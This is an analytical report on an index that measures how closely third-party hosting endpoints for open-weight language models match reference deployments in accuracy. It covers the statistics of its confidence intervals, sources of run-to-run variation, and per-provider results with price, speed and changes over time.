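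Some of these hosts may have improved their software, but 11 are unlikely to have done it at the same time. The reference's score probably changed instead. Only the long-context test had changed, and the reference may have had a lucky result on it under version 1.0 that the new runs did not repeat. If the whole change came from that test, the hosts' long-context percentages must have risen by about 9 points on average. A customer who saw only Google's 6-point gain would probably conclude that Google had improved its software.

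### Faults in the reference

The reference deployment can also have bugs. Muse Spark Open was so new that Artificial Analysis ran it on a development build of SGLang and had to add a separate fix for the tool-call parser. Artificial Analysis does not explain in its methodology what the fix corrected.

If the unpatched parser had returned text as numbers, as the two low-scoring endpoints do, and Artificial Analysis had not noticed, the reference would have scored about 50% on BFCL-500. The two faulty endpoints would have had composites near 100, and the three good ones would have scored about 118% on tool calling, with a composite of 106. Several hosts scoring well above 100% on the same test would have been a strong sign that the reference was at fault.

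This check depends on some hosts being free of the fault. If the mistake is in the files that the developer published, the reference and every host that uses them unchanged will reproduce it. All the endpoints could then score 100 while the model worked less well than its developer intended. The differences that the Hugging Face user found between the published gpt-oss-120b template and OpenAI's specification may be an example of such a mistake.

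A score of 100 also does not mean an endpoint gives the same answers as the reference. Two deployments can each get 150 of the 250 HLE questions right and differ on which ones. To check whether a host serves the model it names, tests compare the outputs themselves.

### The developer's API or the other hosts as the standard

The developer's own API could serve as the standard instead. The developer trained the model and should know how to run it, and many customers regard its service as the original. The developer services that Artificial Analysis has tested have mostly matched its references. Moonshot's endpoint for Kimi K3 scores 100%, according to Artificial Analysis, and DeepSeek's endpoint for V4 Pro scored slightly above the reference in August. Changing the standard would have made little difference for these models. The agreement is also some evidence that the references work properly,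 since Moonshot and DeepSeek presumably set up their services independently.

The developer's API has serious weaknesses as a general standard, though. OpenAI has no endpoint among the 15 that Artificial Analysis lists for gpt-oss-120b, so the index's oldest model would have no standard. The developer can also change its service without notice, and outsiders cannot inspect its precision, parsers or limits. The developer also competes with the other hosts. If Z.ai's endpoint defined 100% for GLM-5.3, a bug at Z.ai would raise every competitor's score, and Z.ai could never score below 100%.

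Another option is to use the hosts' median score as 100%. This would reduce the influence of luck, because the standard would no longer depend on one deployment. The Artificial Analysis page for GLM-5.3 gives composites for 25 endpoints, with a median of 97%. If that median became 100%, an endpoint now at 99% would move to 102%, and the lowest would move from 67% to 69%. The three worst endpoints would still be far below the rest, but some of those at 95% or 96% might no longer count as below the standard.

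The median is vulnerable to shared faults because the hosts are not independent. In the August 2025 mathematics test of gpt-oss-120b, a plain vLLM installation scored 93.3%, the same as the six leading hosts, and Willison thought that most of the six were running the latest vLLM. A bug in that version would have affected nearly all of them, and the median with them. Pooling also works badly for a model with few hosts. Two of the five Muse Spark Open endpoints have the same tool-calling fault, and if a third had it, the faulty result would become the standard. If most hosts began to cut responses short to save money, the median would fall and the index would not show the loss.

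Artificial Analysis' own copy is the better standard because its setup is public and does not change when a host changes its service. It also represents a real option for a large customer, who could download the weights, follow the developer's instructions and run the model without a provider. The other two standards are still useful for checking it. GLM-5.3's median score was 97% and no endpoint reached 100%, which is a good reason to run its reference deployment again.

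## Confidence intervals and what version 1.1 tightened

A second run of the GLM-5.3 reference would almost certainly score differently from the first, even with the same weights, software and questions. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, points out that two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Artificial Analysis therefore runs each test several times and calculates a 95% confidence interval from the spread between runs. An endpoint counts as below the reference only if its whole interval lies under 100.

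### Why two runs differ

Much of the variation comes from sampling. The DeepSeek reference, for example, runs at a temperature of 1.0, so the engine draws each token from the model's full range of candidates. One different token early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different answer.

At a temperature of zero the engine always takes the top candidate, but hosted models' outputs still vary. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. A program that adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1.

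On a shared server, the order of addition depends partly on how many requests the engine is processing together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the row is alone in its batch, the chip splits it between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch has four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two sums can differ in their last digits, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server was. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that in models with experts, other customers' requests can also affect which experts process a token.

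*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributed the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation because repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data gives identical results. The results change when the batch size changes.

Tiny numerical differences can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The researchers ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. In BF16, its accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the accuracy did not vary.

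Arithmetic probably adds much less to the variation when the engine is already sampling at random. Yuan and colleagues also tested this case, averaging 16 sampled runs on each of six configurations. The averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in 32-bit. They attributed the variation mostly to limited precision, but with so few questions, sampling alone would produce a spread of about 1.5 points. With 64 runs, the BF16 figure fell to 0.4, below the 32-bit figure of 0.7. Averaging over repeated runs, as the index does, therefore reduces noise from both sampling and arithmetic.

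Hosts could remove the arithmetic variation, but doing so can make their servers much slower. Zhao and colleagues found that software with a fixed order of addition cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. Their own method, which pads every batch to the same size while generating, recovers much of the speed. *LLM-42* (2026) describes one request for reproducible output that slowed the whole batch and cut throughput by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns explain why reproducible inference is mostly limited to debugging and verification.

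Remedies that need less computation solve only part of the problem. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, recomputed a model's final layer in 32 bits whenever the top candidates were nearly tied. On one type of chip, this raised the share of identical outputs between two 16-bit formats by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, and a busy commercial host would normally run batches larger than eight.

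Testing at temperature zero would not solve the problem either. If every run gave identical answers, the index's confidence interval would shrink to zero, and a difference of one question would look statistically significant. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly would always score 1 instead of averaging 0.6, and one with a 40% chance would always score 0 instead of averaging 0.4. This turns randomness within each question into larger differences between questions, which repeated runs cannot average away.

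### From repeated runs to an interval

The half-width of an interval is the number after the ± sign. For n runs whose scores have a standard deviation of s, it is:

half-width = t × s ÷ √n

The formula divides by √n because an average of many runs varies less than a single run. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in s, which is estimated from a few runs. For a 95% interval, t is 4.303 with three runs, 2.262 with ten and 2.064 with 25. It approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

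Suppose an endpoint scores 56.0%, 57.4% and 58.2% in its three runs of BFCL-500. The mean is 57.2% and s is 1.11 points, so the half-width is 4.303 × 1.11 ÷ 1.73, or 2.8 points. The interval runs from 54.4% to 60.0%, much wider than the range of the three scores, because three runs give little information about how much scores vary from run to run.

Artificial Analysis reports average half-widths for the three tests. Working backwards through the formula gives the typical standard deviation of a single run. The figures for BFCL-500 and HLE-250 are from version 1.0, but version 1.1 didn't change the number of runs for either test.

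| Test | Runs | t | t ÷ √n | Average half-width (points) | Implied s (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-500 | 3 | 4.303 | 2.48 | ±2.9 | 1.2 |
| HLE-250 | 10 | 2.262 | 0.72 | ±1.6 | 2.2 |
| AA-LCR-25, version 1.0 | 10 | 2.262 | 0.72 | ±4.7 | 6.6 |
| AA-LCR-25, version 1.1 | 25 | 2.064 | 0.41 | ±2.6 | 6.3 |

Scores on the long-context test vary most from run to run because each of its 25 questions is worth 4 points. BFCL-500 has the steadiest scores, but its confidence interval is wide because the t critical value is large for three runs.

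To get an interval for the composite, Artificial Analysis combines the three tests in quadrature, which means squaring the half-widths, adding them and taking the square root. This gives a smaller total than simple addition because independent errors partly cancel. The calculation also has to include the reference's uncertainty, since a score of 97% could mean that the endpoint was unlucky or that the reference was lucky. For an endpoint close to the reference, a standard approximation for each test is:

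H = 100 × √(endpoint half-width² + reference half-width²) ÷ reference score

The composite's half-width is then √(H₁² + H₂² + H₃²) ÷ 3.

GLM-5.3's reference scores are 57.3% on BFCL-500 and 63.6% on HLE-250. If its reference score on AA-LCR-25 were 70%, and all the runs had average noise, the values of H would be 7.2, 3.6 and 5.3, and the composite's half-width would be ±3.2. The average half-width across the index is larger, partly because some reference scores are much lower. For example, gpt-oss-120b had a reference score of 37% on BFCL-500 in August, and at that score tool calling alone would contribute ±3.7.

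When the endpoint and the reference are equally noisy, including the reference's noise makes the interval about 41% wider. Leaving it out would make the results look more precise, but it would treat one set of runs on Artificial Analysis' own machines as exact.

### What the extra runs changed

The average interval on the long-context test narrowed from ±4.7 to ±2.6 points across the 48 endpoints and references that Artificial Analysis scored under both versions. The extra runs explain nearly all of this. Going from 10 runs to 25 lowers t ÷ √n in the formula from 0.715 to 0.413, which would narrow ±4.7 to ±2.7, so the corrected answer keys and new grader may not have made the scores any steadier.

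The composite's interval narrowed less, from ±5.5 to ±4.3 points on average across 45 endpoints, because the other two tests did not change. The long-context test's share of the composite's squared half-width fell from a little over half in version 1.0 to a little over a quarter. Even if the long-context test had no noise, the composite's interval would still be about ±3.6 points.

The composite moved by an average of 1.6 points between versions, and chance alone could produce most of that change. If the reference scores about 65% on the long-context test, noise in the old and new runs of that test would move the composite by about 1.4 points on average, even if the provider, the answer keys and the grader stayed the same. A change of one or two points between versions is weak evidence that a provider has improved or worsened.

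BFCL-500 now has the widest interval of the three tests. Two more runs would narrow it considerably, because t falls from 4.303 with three runs to 2.776 with five. Its half-width would drop from ±2.9 to about ±1.5, and the composite's average half-width would drop to about ±3.3. Each endpoint would need 1,000 more tool-calling attempts, most of them far shorter than the 375 long-document attempts that version 1.1 added.

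A better estimate of s may narrow the interval without new runs. Estimating s from three overall scores is unreliable. If scores follow a normal distribution, s will by chance be less than half the true standard deviation for about one endpoint in five, and more than one and a half times it for about one in ten. Two equally steady endpoints can therefore get intervals of very different widths. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends measuring how much the answers to each question vary and averaging over all the questions. In Wang's simulation, with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

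Wang's method would need a multiplier of only about 1.96 for the 500 tasks in BFCL-500, and the existing three runs would give an average half-width of about ±1.5. But it assumes that the answers within a run vary independently. If a temporary problem at a host affects many answers in the same run, Wang's question-by-question method will underestimate the noise. Artificial Analysis' method compares whole runs and will include that noise, so it is safer for an unstable endpoint, though it uses the data less efficiently when the endpoint is stable.

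### The smallest loss the index can detect

With an average interval of ±4.3, Artificial Analysis classifies an endpoint as below the reference only if it scores below 95.7. Each test makes up a third of the composite, so an endpoint whose whole loss is on one test has to lose about 13% of the reference's score on that test to be classified this way. Under version 1.0, it had to lose about 16.5%.

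Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints are almost exactly on this line. They produce fewer reasoning tokens than the reference and score 48.4% and 48.6% on HLE-250, against its 55.4%, for relative losses of 12.6% and 12.3%. If they matched the reference on the other two tests, their composites would be 95.8 and 95.9, and an interval of average width would just include 100. Their actual verdicts depend on their other scores and on how noisy their own runs were.

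The gap is much clearer on HLE-250 alone. The endpoints are about 7 points behind, and with average noise of ±1.6 on each side, the interval for the difference is about ±2.3 points. The composite averages in two tests that the fault does not affect, which makes the loss smaller and adds their noise. A customer who needs hard reasoning should therefore look at the HLE-250 result even if the composite is in line.

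An endpoint with a known fault may already be counted as statistically in line with the reference. For GLM-5.3 Flash, Artificial Analysis describes two endpoints with low output caps, two that reason less and two that return tool arguments in the wrong form, but it counts only five endpoints below the reference. The other possible explanation is that one endpoint has two of these faults.

The index also won't reliably catch a loss of 13% on one test, because an endpoint whose true composite is exactly at the cut-off has about an even chance of scoring above or below it in a given measurement. Researchers often design experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, and Miller gives a formula for the smallest effect that meets this standard. For an interval of ±4.3, that is a true loss of about 6 points on the composite, or 18% on a single test. The index is well suited to finding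 output caps that destroy half the answers, but it will often miss a loss of one answer in ten.

### In line with the reference

When an interval includes 100, the tests have not detected a difference from the reference, but there may still be one. An endpoint that scores 96.5 with an interval of ±4.3 is in line with the reference, but it could also have a loss of almost 8%. At the August launch, Artificial Analysis used the phrase "reference parity", which suggests equality. The current methodology more accurately describes such an endpoint as "not statistically distinguishable" from the reference.

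In an equivalence test, the tester would first choose a margin too small to matter, such as 5 points, and the endpoint would pass only if the data ruled out a larger difference in either direction. With that margin, the usual form of the test requires a 90% confidence interval that fits entirely between 95 and 105. An average 95% interval of ±4.3 corresponds to a 90% interval of about ±3.6, so the endpoint would have to score between 98.6 and 101.4.

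| Endpoint's score and 95% interval | Artificial Analysis' verdict | Equivalence test with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ± 4.3 | In line | Equivalent |
| 96.5 ± 4.3 | In line | Not shown |
| 91 ± 10 | In line | Not shown |
| 97 ± 2 | Below | Equivalent |

In these hypothetical cases, the current rule can place an erratic endpoint in line with the reference at 91 and a very steady one below it at 97. The steady endpoint would pass an equivalence test, because the tester has already judged its small loss acceptable. All 22 endpoints for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 are in line, with scores from 97.5 to 101.4, but the lowest would fail the equivalence test if its noise were average.

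A customer who only cares about losses could drop the upper limit and require evidence that the endpoint is no more than 5 points worse. In both versions, the margin is hard to choose, because five points may be trivial for someone summarising emails and unacceptable for someone automating bookings. Artificial Analysis avoids this choice by testing only for a difference. It publishes each score and interval, so customers can apply their own margin.

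### Chance results among 103 endpoints

A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, 2.5% on each side. If all 103 endpoints were equal to their references, about 2.6 would appear below the reference by chance. The actual number may be lower, because adding half-widths in quadrature, each calculated with its own t multiplier, tends to make the combined interval slightly too wide.

Chance cannot explain most of the 24 low results. Artificial Analysis also found specific causes for nearly all of them, such as output caps and corrupted tool calls. Seeing these causes in the responses is separate evidence that the losses are real. One endpoint has low scores on HLE-250 and AA-LCR-25 with no visible truncation or reduction in reasoning. It is the most obvious candidate for a false alarm, although bad luck on two tests is less likely than on one.

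Researchers who run many comparisons often apply a stricter standard. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how search and other conditions affect benchmark results, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests. This correction is meant to limit the share of false alarms among the positive results. It ranks the comparisons by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. For an expected false-alarm share of 5%, the k-th smallest of 103 p-values must be no larger than 5% × k ÷ 103.

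For all 24 low results to remain significant, the 24th-smallest p-value would have to be below about 1.2%. This is roughly the same as widening an average interval from ±4.3 to ±5.5, which moves the cut-off from 95.7 to 94.5. The correction would not affect the endpoints that score 67 or 78, but a few that score about 95 could lose significance.

Sharing a reference also makes false alarms arrive together. Suppose 26 endpoints for one model are all equal to the reference and each is as noisy as the reference. If the reference's score matches its long-run average, the expected number of false alarms is less than 0.1. If the reference scores two standard errors too high by chance, about 3 points on the composite, the expected number rises to nearly six. Six simultaneous failures could therefore all come from one high reference run, so they are weaker evidence of a widespread fault than a customer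 might think.

This matters most for GLM-5.3, whose endpoints all score under 100. A reference score that was slightly too high by chance could have pushed some of the model's ten low results below the threshold, though not the three below 80.

Running the references more times would be an inexpensive way to narrow the intervals, because there are only six references and each extra run of a model's reference improves the comparison for every endpoint of that model. If the references had no noise, the average composite interval would fall from ±4.3 to about ±3.0 with no extra requests to providers.

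### Repeated runs and other questions

All these intervals describe how an endpoint would score if Artificial Analysis ran the same questions again, not how it would score on different ones. AA-LCR-25 has only 25 questions, so its interval is a limited guide for a customer who wants to know how an endpoint handles contracts and other long documents in general.

Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The variance of a score then has two parts:

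variance = (V + W ÷ K) ÷ n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of runs. V measures how much the model's chance of a correct answer differs between questions, and W measures how much its answers to the same question vary. More runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which gives V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. For a single model's score on a test with 25 questions, the half-widths would be:

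| What the interval describes | 10 runs | 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same 25 questions | ±5.1 points | ±3.2 points |
| Similar questions in general | ±12.4 points | ±11.8 points |

The extra runs greatly narrow the first interval and barely change the second. The 25 questions may also be less independent than this calculation assumes, since some may share a set of documents. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large.

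Wang criticises another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs. Wang accepts such intervals when the specific questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions, but argues that most evaluations are meant to measure a broader ability. In February 2026, *New Report* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST lets evaluators choose which to measure but asks them to state their choice. Artificial Analysis' intervals are for benchmark accuracy.

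Artificial Analysis could reply that the index compares two copies of the same model on the same questions. If an endpoint matches the reference, it has the same chance as the reference of answering each question correctly, so differences in difficulty cancel and the only remaining noise is variation between runs. This is a good defence of the "below the reference" verdict, because a significant gap on 25 fixed questions is evidence of a real difference between the deployments, even if the gap might differ on other questions.

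Wang's measurements support this reply. Among versions of a model that started training from the same point, the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the noise from randomness in the answers. Two healthy deployments of identical weights should differ even less.

However, the reply does not apply to the size of a loss. Suppose a fault ruins the answers to 5 of the 25 long-context questions. Twenty-five runs measure the loss on those questions precisely, but a different set of 25 might have contained two or eight that triggered the fault. The 20% loss is therefore compatible with a fault that affects anywhere from about 4% to 36% of similar questions. The reply also gives little support to an "in line" verdict. A fault that affects 4% of long-document questions has a 36% chance of affecting none of the 25, in which case repeating the test would not reveal it.

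More questions would help with both problems. Six runs of all 100 AA-LCR questions would take 600 attempts, slightly fewer than the present 625. In Miller's example, the half-width for similar questions in general would fall from ±11.8 to ±6.5 points, while the noise between runs would stay about the same. But the other 75 questions are easier on average, so the full set might be less sensitive to faults.

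## Results for 103 endpoints, with price, speed and change over time

Most endpoints in version 1.1 score close to their references, and the worst results come from three of the six models. Artificial Analysis took these measurements between 8 October and 4 November 2026:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Below reference | In line with reference | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 67.2 | 99.3 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
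| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2 | 104.0 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 78.6 | 104.2 | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.0 | 101.5 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Muse Spark Open | 93.4 | 99.9 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 97.5 | 101.4 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| All six models | 67.2 | 104.2 | 24 | 79 | 103 |

### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3

None of the 22 DeepSeek endpoints scored below its reference, but ten GLM-5.3 endpoints did. If every endpoint in the index had the same 23% chance of a low score, the chance that none of the 22 would score low is about 0.3%. The difference between the models is therefore probably either real or caused by their references.

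The DeepSeek endpoints' scores differ about as much as those of identical endpoints would. With average noise and reference scores like GLM-5.3's, the scores of 22 identical endpoints would spread over about 3 points by chance. The actual spread is 3.9 points.

On its late-November page, Artificial Analysis scores three GLM-5.3 endpoints at 67%, 73% and 77%, and the other 22 with a score at 95% to 99%. If the GLM-5.3 reference had scored two points too high by chance, the corrected range for those 22 would be 97% to 101%, almost the same as DeepSeek's. An error of that size would not explain the three lowest scores, or the three endpoints whose tool-calling faults Artificial Analysis observed directly.

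The three worst endpoints cut off long responses, so the damage depends on both the host's limit and how much the model writes. If DeepSeek's model reasons more briefly than GLM-5.3, the same limit would affect it less. Comparing the two references' response lengths would test this.

Hosts' experience with a model is a less likely explanation. The "1017" in the DeepSeek model's name suggests a release on 17 October, which would have given hosts less than three weeks to work with it, while gpt-oss-120b is over a year old and still has five low endpoints. Official 4-bit weights, which leave hosts little to compress, don't explain it either, because gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 also have them and both have endpoints below the reference.

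The pattern predates the current models. At the August launch, Artificial Analysis found most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro in line with the reference, while the most restrictive GLM-5.2 endpoints scored half the reference or less on HLE-250. Hosts may carry their settings over from one version of a model to the next. The totals don't show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from its hosts, because the two models have different sets of hosts.

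### Named scores for gpt-oss-120b

Artificial Analysis listed 15 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b on 24 November. The version 1.0 scores in this table come from its 25 October page, *gpt-oss-120b (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*. Cost and time are for an average task in the company's Intelligence Index. Failed requests ended in an error, a rate limit or a timeout during the company's separate speed tests.

| Endpoint | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Failed requests |
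|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% | 104% | $0.35 | 11.2 | 3.4% |
| Nebius | 97% | 102% | $0.35 | 5.9 | 7.8% |
| Baseten | – | 100% | $0.24 | 6.6 | 0.9% |
| CoreWeave | 98% | 100% | $0.07 | 11.0 | 11.9% |
| Crusoe | – | 100% | $0.12 | 4.9 | 0.0% |
| SambaNova | 98% | 99% | $0.49 | 3.0 | 2.2% |
| DeepInfra | 97% | 98% | $0.09 | 86.0 | 31.6% |
| Scaleway | 97% | 98% | $0.39 | 10.3 | 0.0% |
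| Microsoft Azure | 93% | 97% | $0.35 | 3.8 | 0.8% |
| Parasail | 98% | 97% | $0.17 | 7.3 | 0.0% |
| Novita | 91% | 93% | $0.12 | 7.0 | 1.0% |
| Cerebras | 87% | 92% | $0.76 | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Groq | 86% | 90% | $0.32 | 3.7 | 4.7% |
| Together AI | 77% | 81% | $0.35 | 16.6 | 7.3% |
| Google Vertex | 72% | 78% | $0.21 | 6.3 | 0.0% |

A host's score on one model is a poor guide to its score on another. Together AI reaches only 81% of the reference's accuracy on gpt-oss-120b but 101% on Kimi K3, where it ties with Parasail for the highest score. Amazon Bedrock leads on gpt-oss-120b and scores 99% on Kimi K3.

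A high score also doesn't guarantee that an endpoint is reliable. DeepInfra's endpoint scores 98%, but almost a third of its requests in the speed tests failed. At that failure rate, a program that sends ten requests would avoid errors only about 2% of the time, assuming failures are independent.

### Accuracy, price and speed

Cheaper endpoints don't tend to score worse. The rank correlation between price and accuracy is about −0.1 for the 15 gpt-oss-120b endpoints and 0.0 for the 25 scored GLM-5.3 endpoints. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy always rises with price, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 with the statement that "Providers trade off accuracy to optimize for speed and cost." If they do, these results suggest that customers don't get lower prices in return.

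The cheapest GLM-5.3 endpoint costs $0.45 per task and scores 96%, while the most expensive costs $34.52, about 77 times as much, and scores 67%. The other two endpoints with very low scores cost $7.39 and $4.53, compared with a typical price of about $4.92. The cheapest gpt-oss-120b endpoint, CoreWeave's, scores 100%.

Speed has a clearer relation to accuracy for GLM-5.3, and unexpectedly, the faster endpoints tend to score higher. Seven of the eight scored endpoints that finish a task in under ten minutes score 98% or 99%, compared with one of the six that take more than twenty minutes. Stopping early doesn't make an endpoint look faster, because Artificial Analysis calculates task time by dividing the model's usual number of output tokens by the endpoint's speed. Good engineering may improve both speed and accuracy, though most of the accuracy differences are only two or three points and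 could partly be chance.

For gpt-oss-120b, speed and accuracy are almost unrelated. Cerebras has by far the fastest endpoint and scores 92%, so its customers may be giving up some accuracy for speed. SambaNova has the second-fastest endpoint and scores 99%. Customers of the two least accurate endpoints, Google's and Together AI's, don't seem to get anything in exchange, since Crusoe's is cheaper, faster and more accurate than both.

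These comparisons don't rule out that individual hosts sacrifice accuracy to save money, because a host can keep the savings instead of lowering its price, and hosts also differ in hardware, electricity costs and profit margins. Two endpoints from the same company make a better comparison. When the index launched in August, DeepInfra sold a standard gpt-oss-120b endpoint that ran at 45 tokens per second and scored 97%, and a more expensive "Turbo" one that ran at 180 and scored 84%, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*. DeepInfra seems to have given up accuracy for speed. But one GLM-5.3 provider sells 4-bit weights at two speeds, for $2.22 and $9.85 per task, and both endpoints score 99%.

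Storing weights in 4 bits saves hosts a lot of money. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · B300 · Precision comparison*, which covers earlier models in the GLM family, a million tokens cost $0.61 at 4 bits and $1.48 at 8 bits on the same type of chip. All three endpoints that serve GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits are in line with the reference, so a host can apparently make one of its largest savings without a loss in accuracy that the index detects.

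A customer can lose much more accuracy by turning down the reasoning effort than by choosing a cheap host. On Z.ai's own service, the low setting for GLM-5.3 cuts the cost per task from $5.01 to $1.57, but it also lowers the model's Intelligence Index score from 32 to 23, according to Artificial Analysis' *Zai*. The cheapest host runs the model at full effort for less than a third of the low setting's cost, with 96% of the reference's accuracy, though it takes 23.7 minutes per task against 11.8.

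### The 90% filter

Artificial Analysis has begun to use accuracy to decide which endpoints appear in other comparisons. A chart in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* plots cost per task against time per task only for endpoints that score at least 90% on the accuracy index. Without this filter, an endpoint that cut off half its answers could appear to be the best value.

The filter uses only the score, not the confidence interval, so its result can differ from the verdict of "below the reference". It would admit all four Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open endpoints that scored below their references, since the lowest scores for those models are 91.0 and 93.4. It would also admit most of GLM-5.3's ten low endpoints. But it would exclude an erratic endpoint that scored 89, even if its interval included 100.

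The filter would mislead someone building a booking agent. The two Muse Spark Open endpoints that return booking IDs in the wrong form have composite scores above 90 but only 84% and 86% of the reference's tool-calling accuracy.

Requiring 90% on each test separately would exclude both of them. It would also exclude the two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints that reason less than the reference, because they keep about 87% of the reference's accuracy on HLE-250. But the rule would exclude more endpoints by chance, because a single test is noisier than the composite.

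Groq's gpt-oss-120b endpoint has a published score of 90%, but that figure is rounded, so the exact score could be slightly above or below the 90% line. If its interval is of average width, its true score could be anywhere from about 86% to 94%.

A cut-off at 90 is still reasonable for a chart about price and speed. A customer who can accept a small loss probably wants to see an endpoint at 94%, even if the loss is statistically significant.

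### Changes between August and November

The accuracy scores are updated much less often than the services change. Artificial Analysis promised in August to refresh the scores for all listed endpoints periodically, but 13 gpt-oss-120b endpoints had the same rounded scores on 25 October as on 5 August. New measurements would almost certainly have changed some of them by chance, so the October page was probably showing results nearly twelve weeks old.

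Google's speed fell from 423 to 185 tokens per second over those weeks, and CoreWeave's rose from 33 to 102. DeepInfra's Turbo endpoint dropped from 180 to 47, slightly slower than its standard endpoint, but still had its August accuracy score of 84%. Some of these changes may only reflect how busy the servers were, but others may have come from new software or hardware, which could also have changed the accuracy.

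Reliability and speed can change within days. On 19 November, 14.9% of requests to Azure's gpt-oss-120b endpoint failed, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*. Five days later, 0.8% failed. DeepInfra's time per task rose from 48 to 86 minutes over the same five days, and no accuracy score changed.

The new accuracy scores in version 1.1 are weak evidence that any host improved. The gpt-oss-120b scores rose by 3 points on average, probably because the reference's own result changed. New answer keys or a more lenient grader would probably have raised Kimi K3's scores too, but the scores of the nine Kimi K3 endpoints in both versions rose by only 0.6 points on average, and none moved by more than two points. The earlier Kimi K3 scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*.

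Relative to the common 3-point rise, Google gained 3 points and Parasail lost 4. Noise in the two long-context measurements would typically change a host's score by about 1.5 points, so a couple of changes this large among 13 endpoints are not strong evidence of a repair or a new fault.

Low-scoring endpoints also disappear from the lists. Cloudflare (70%), Fireworks (86%) and Databricks (89%) all had gpt-oss-120b scores in August but were gone by 25 October. Their departure alone raised the average August score from 90% to 92%. The Kimi K3 endpoint that scored 91.0 was missing by 24 November, when the lowest remaining score was 95%. Artificial Analysis does not explain why these endpoints disappeared. The hosts may have stopped offering the models.

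Over a longer period, some hosts' rankings seem to have changed. Durner reported in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that soon after the release of gpt-oss in 2025, Amazon Bedrock trailed the leaders by 6.3 percentage points on a science test and 4.9 on an instruction-following test. Durner added that later results were better, and Bedrock now has the highest score for the model. Together AI tied for first place on the 2025 mathematics test but scores 81% on the current index. The mathematics test involved no tools or long documents, however, so Together AI's endpoint may have had the same weaknesses then.

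### Providers' responses

Hosts have described fixes to their gpt-oss services, but have not presented them as responses to the index. Fireworks AI wrote that the first release of gpt-oss had tool-calling bugs that caused malformed outputs and failed calls, and that its engineers had found and fixed a critical one. It also reported that OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, had named Fireworks' implementation the best for tool calling. Fireworks' endpoint scored 86% when the index launched, but that score also covers reasoning and long documents, so both assessments may be right.

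A thread on Groq's community forum, *Gpt-oss-20b/120b decreased performance*, describes the kind of change that a dated score may not reflect. After a customer complained that the model had become worse, someone writing for Groq said that "quietly improving the GPT-OSS services" had affected the production models, and hoped that customers would now see fewer tool-calling errors. Another customer replied that the fixes had not helped and threatened to move to a competitor.

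### Tuning to the test

Hosts already use Artificial Analysis' speed results in their advertising. Baseten promoted "the world's fastest API for GLM-5.2", citing Artificial Analysis' measurement of more than 280 tokens per second. Clarifai gave a measured speed of 313 tokens per second for its gpt-oss-120b endpoint in a press release (PR Newswire, 2025). An accuracy ranking could have the same commercial value, which gives hosts a reason to improve their scores.

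Many of the changes a host might make to score better, such as raising its output cap or repairing its parser, would also help its customers. Hosts can start with the notes that Artificial Analysis publishes on faulty endpoints. The 90% filter gives a weaker incentive, since a host that cut its accuracy from 99% to 91% would still appear in the chart.

A dishonest host could instead recognise the test questions and treat them better than other requests. This is most tempting when an honest fix is expensive. For example, raising an output cap for all customers ties up hardware with long responses, while raising it only for questions from Humanity's Last Exam costs almost nothing. In version 1.1, each long-context question arrives 25 times with the same 100,000 tokens of documents, so a host could spot the test from the repetition without having seen the dataset.

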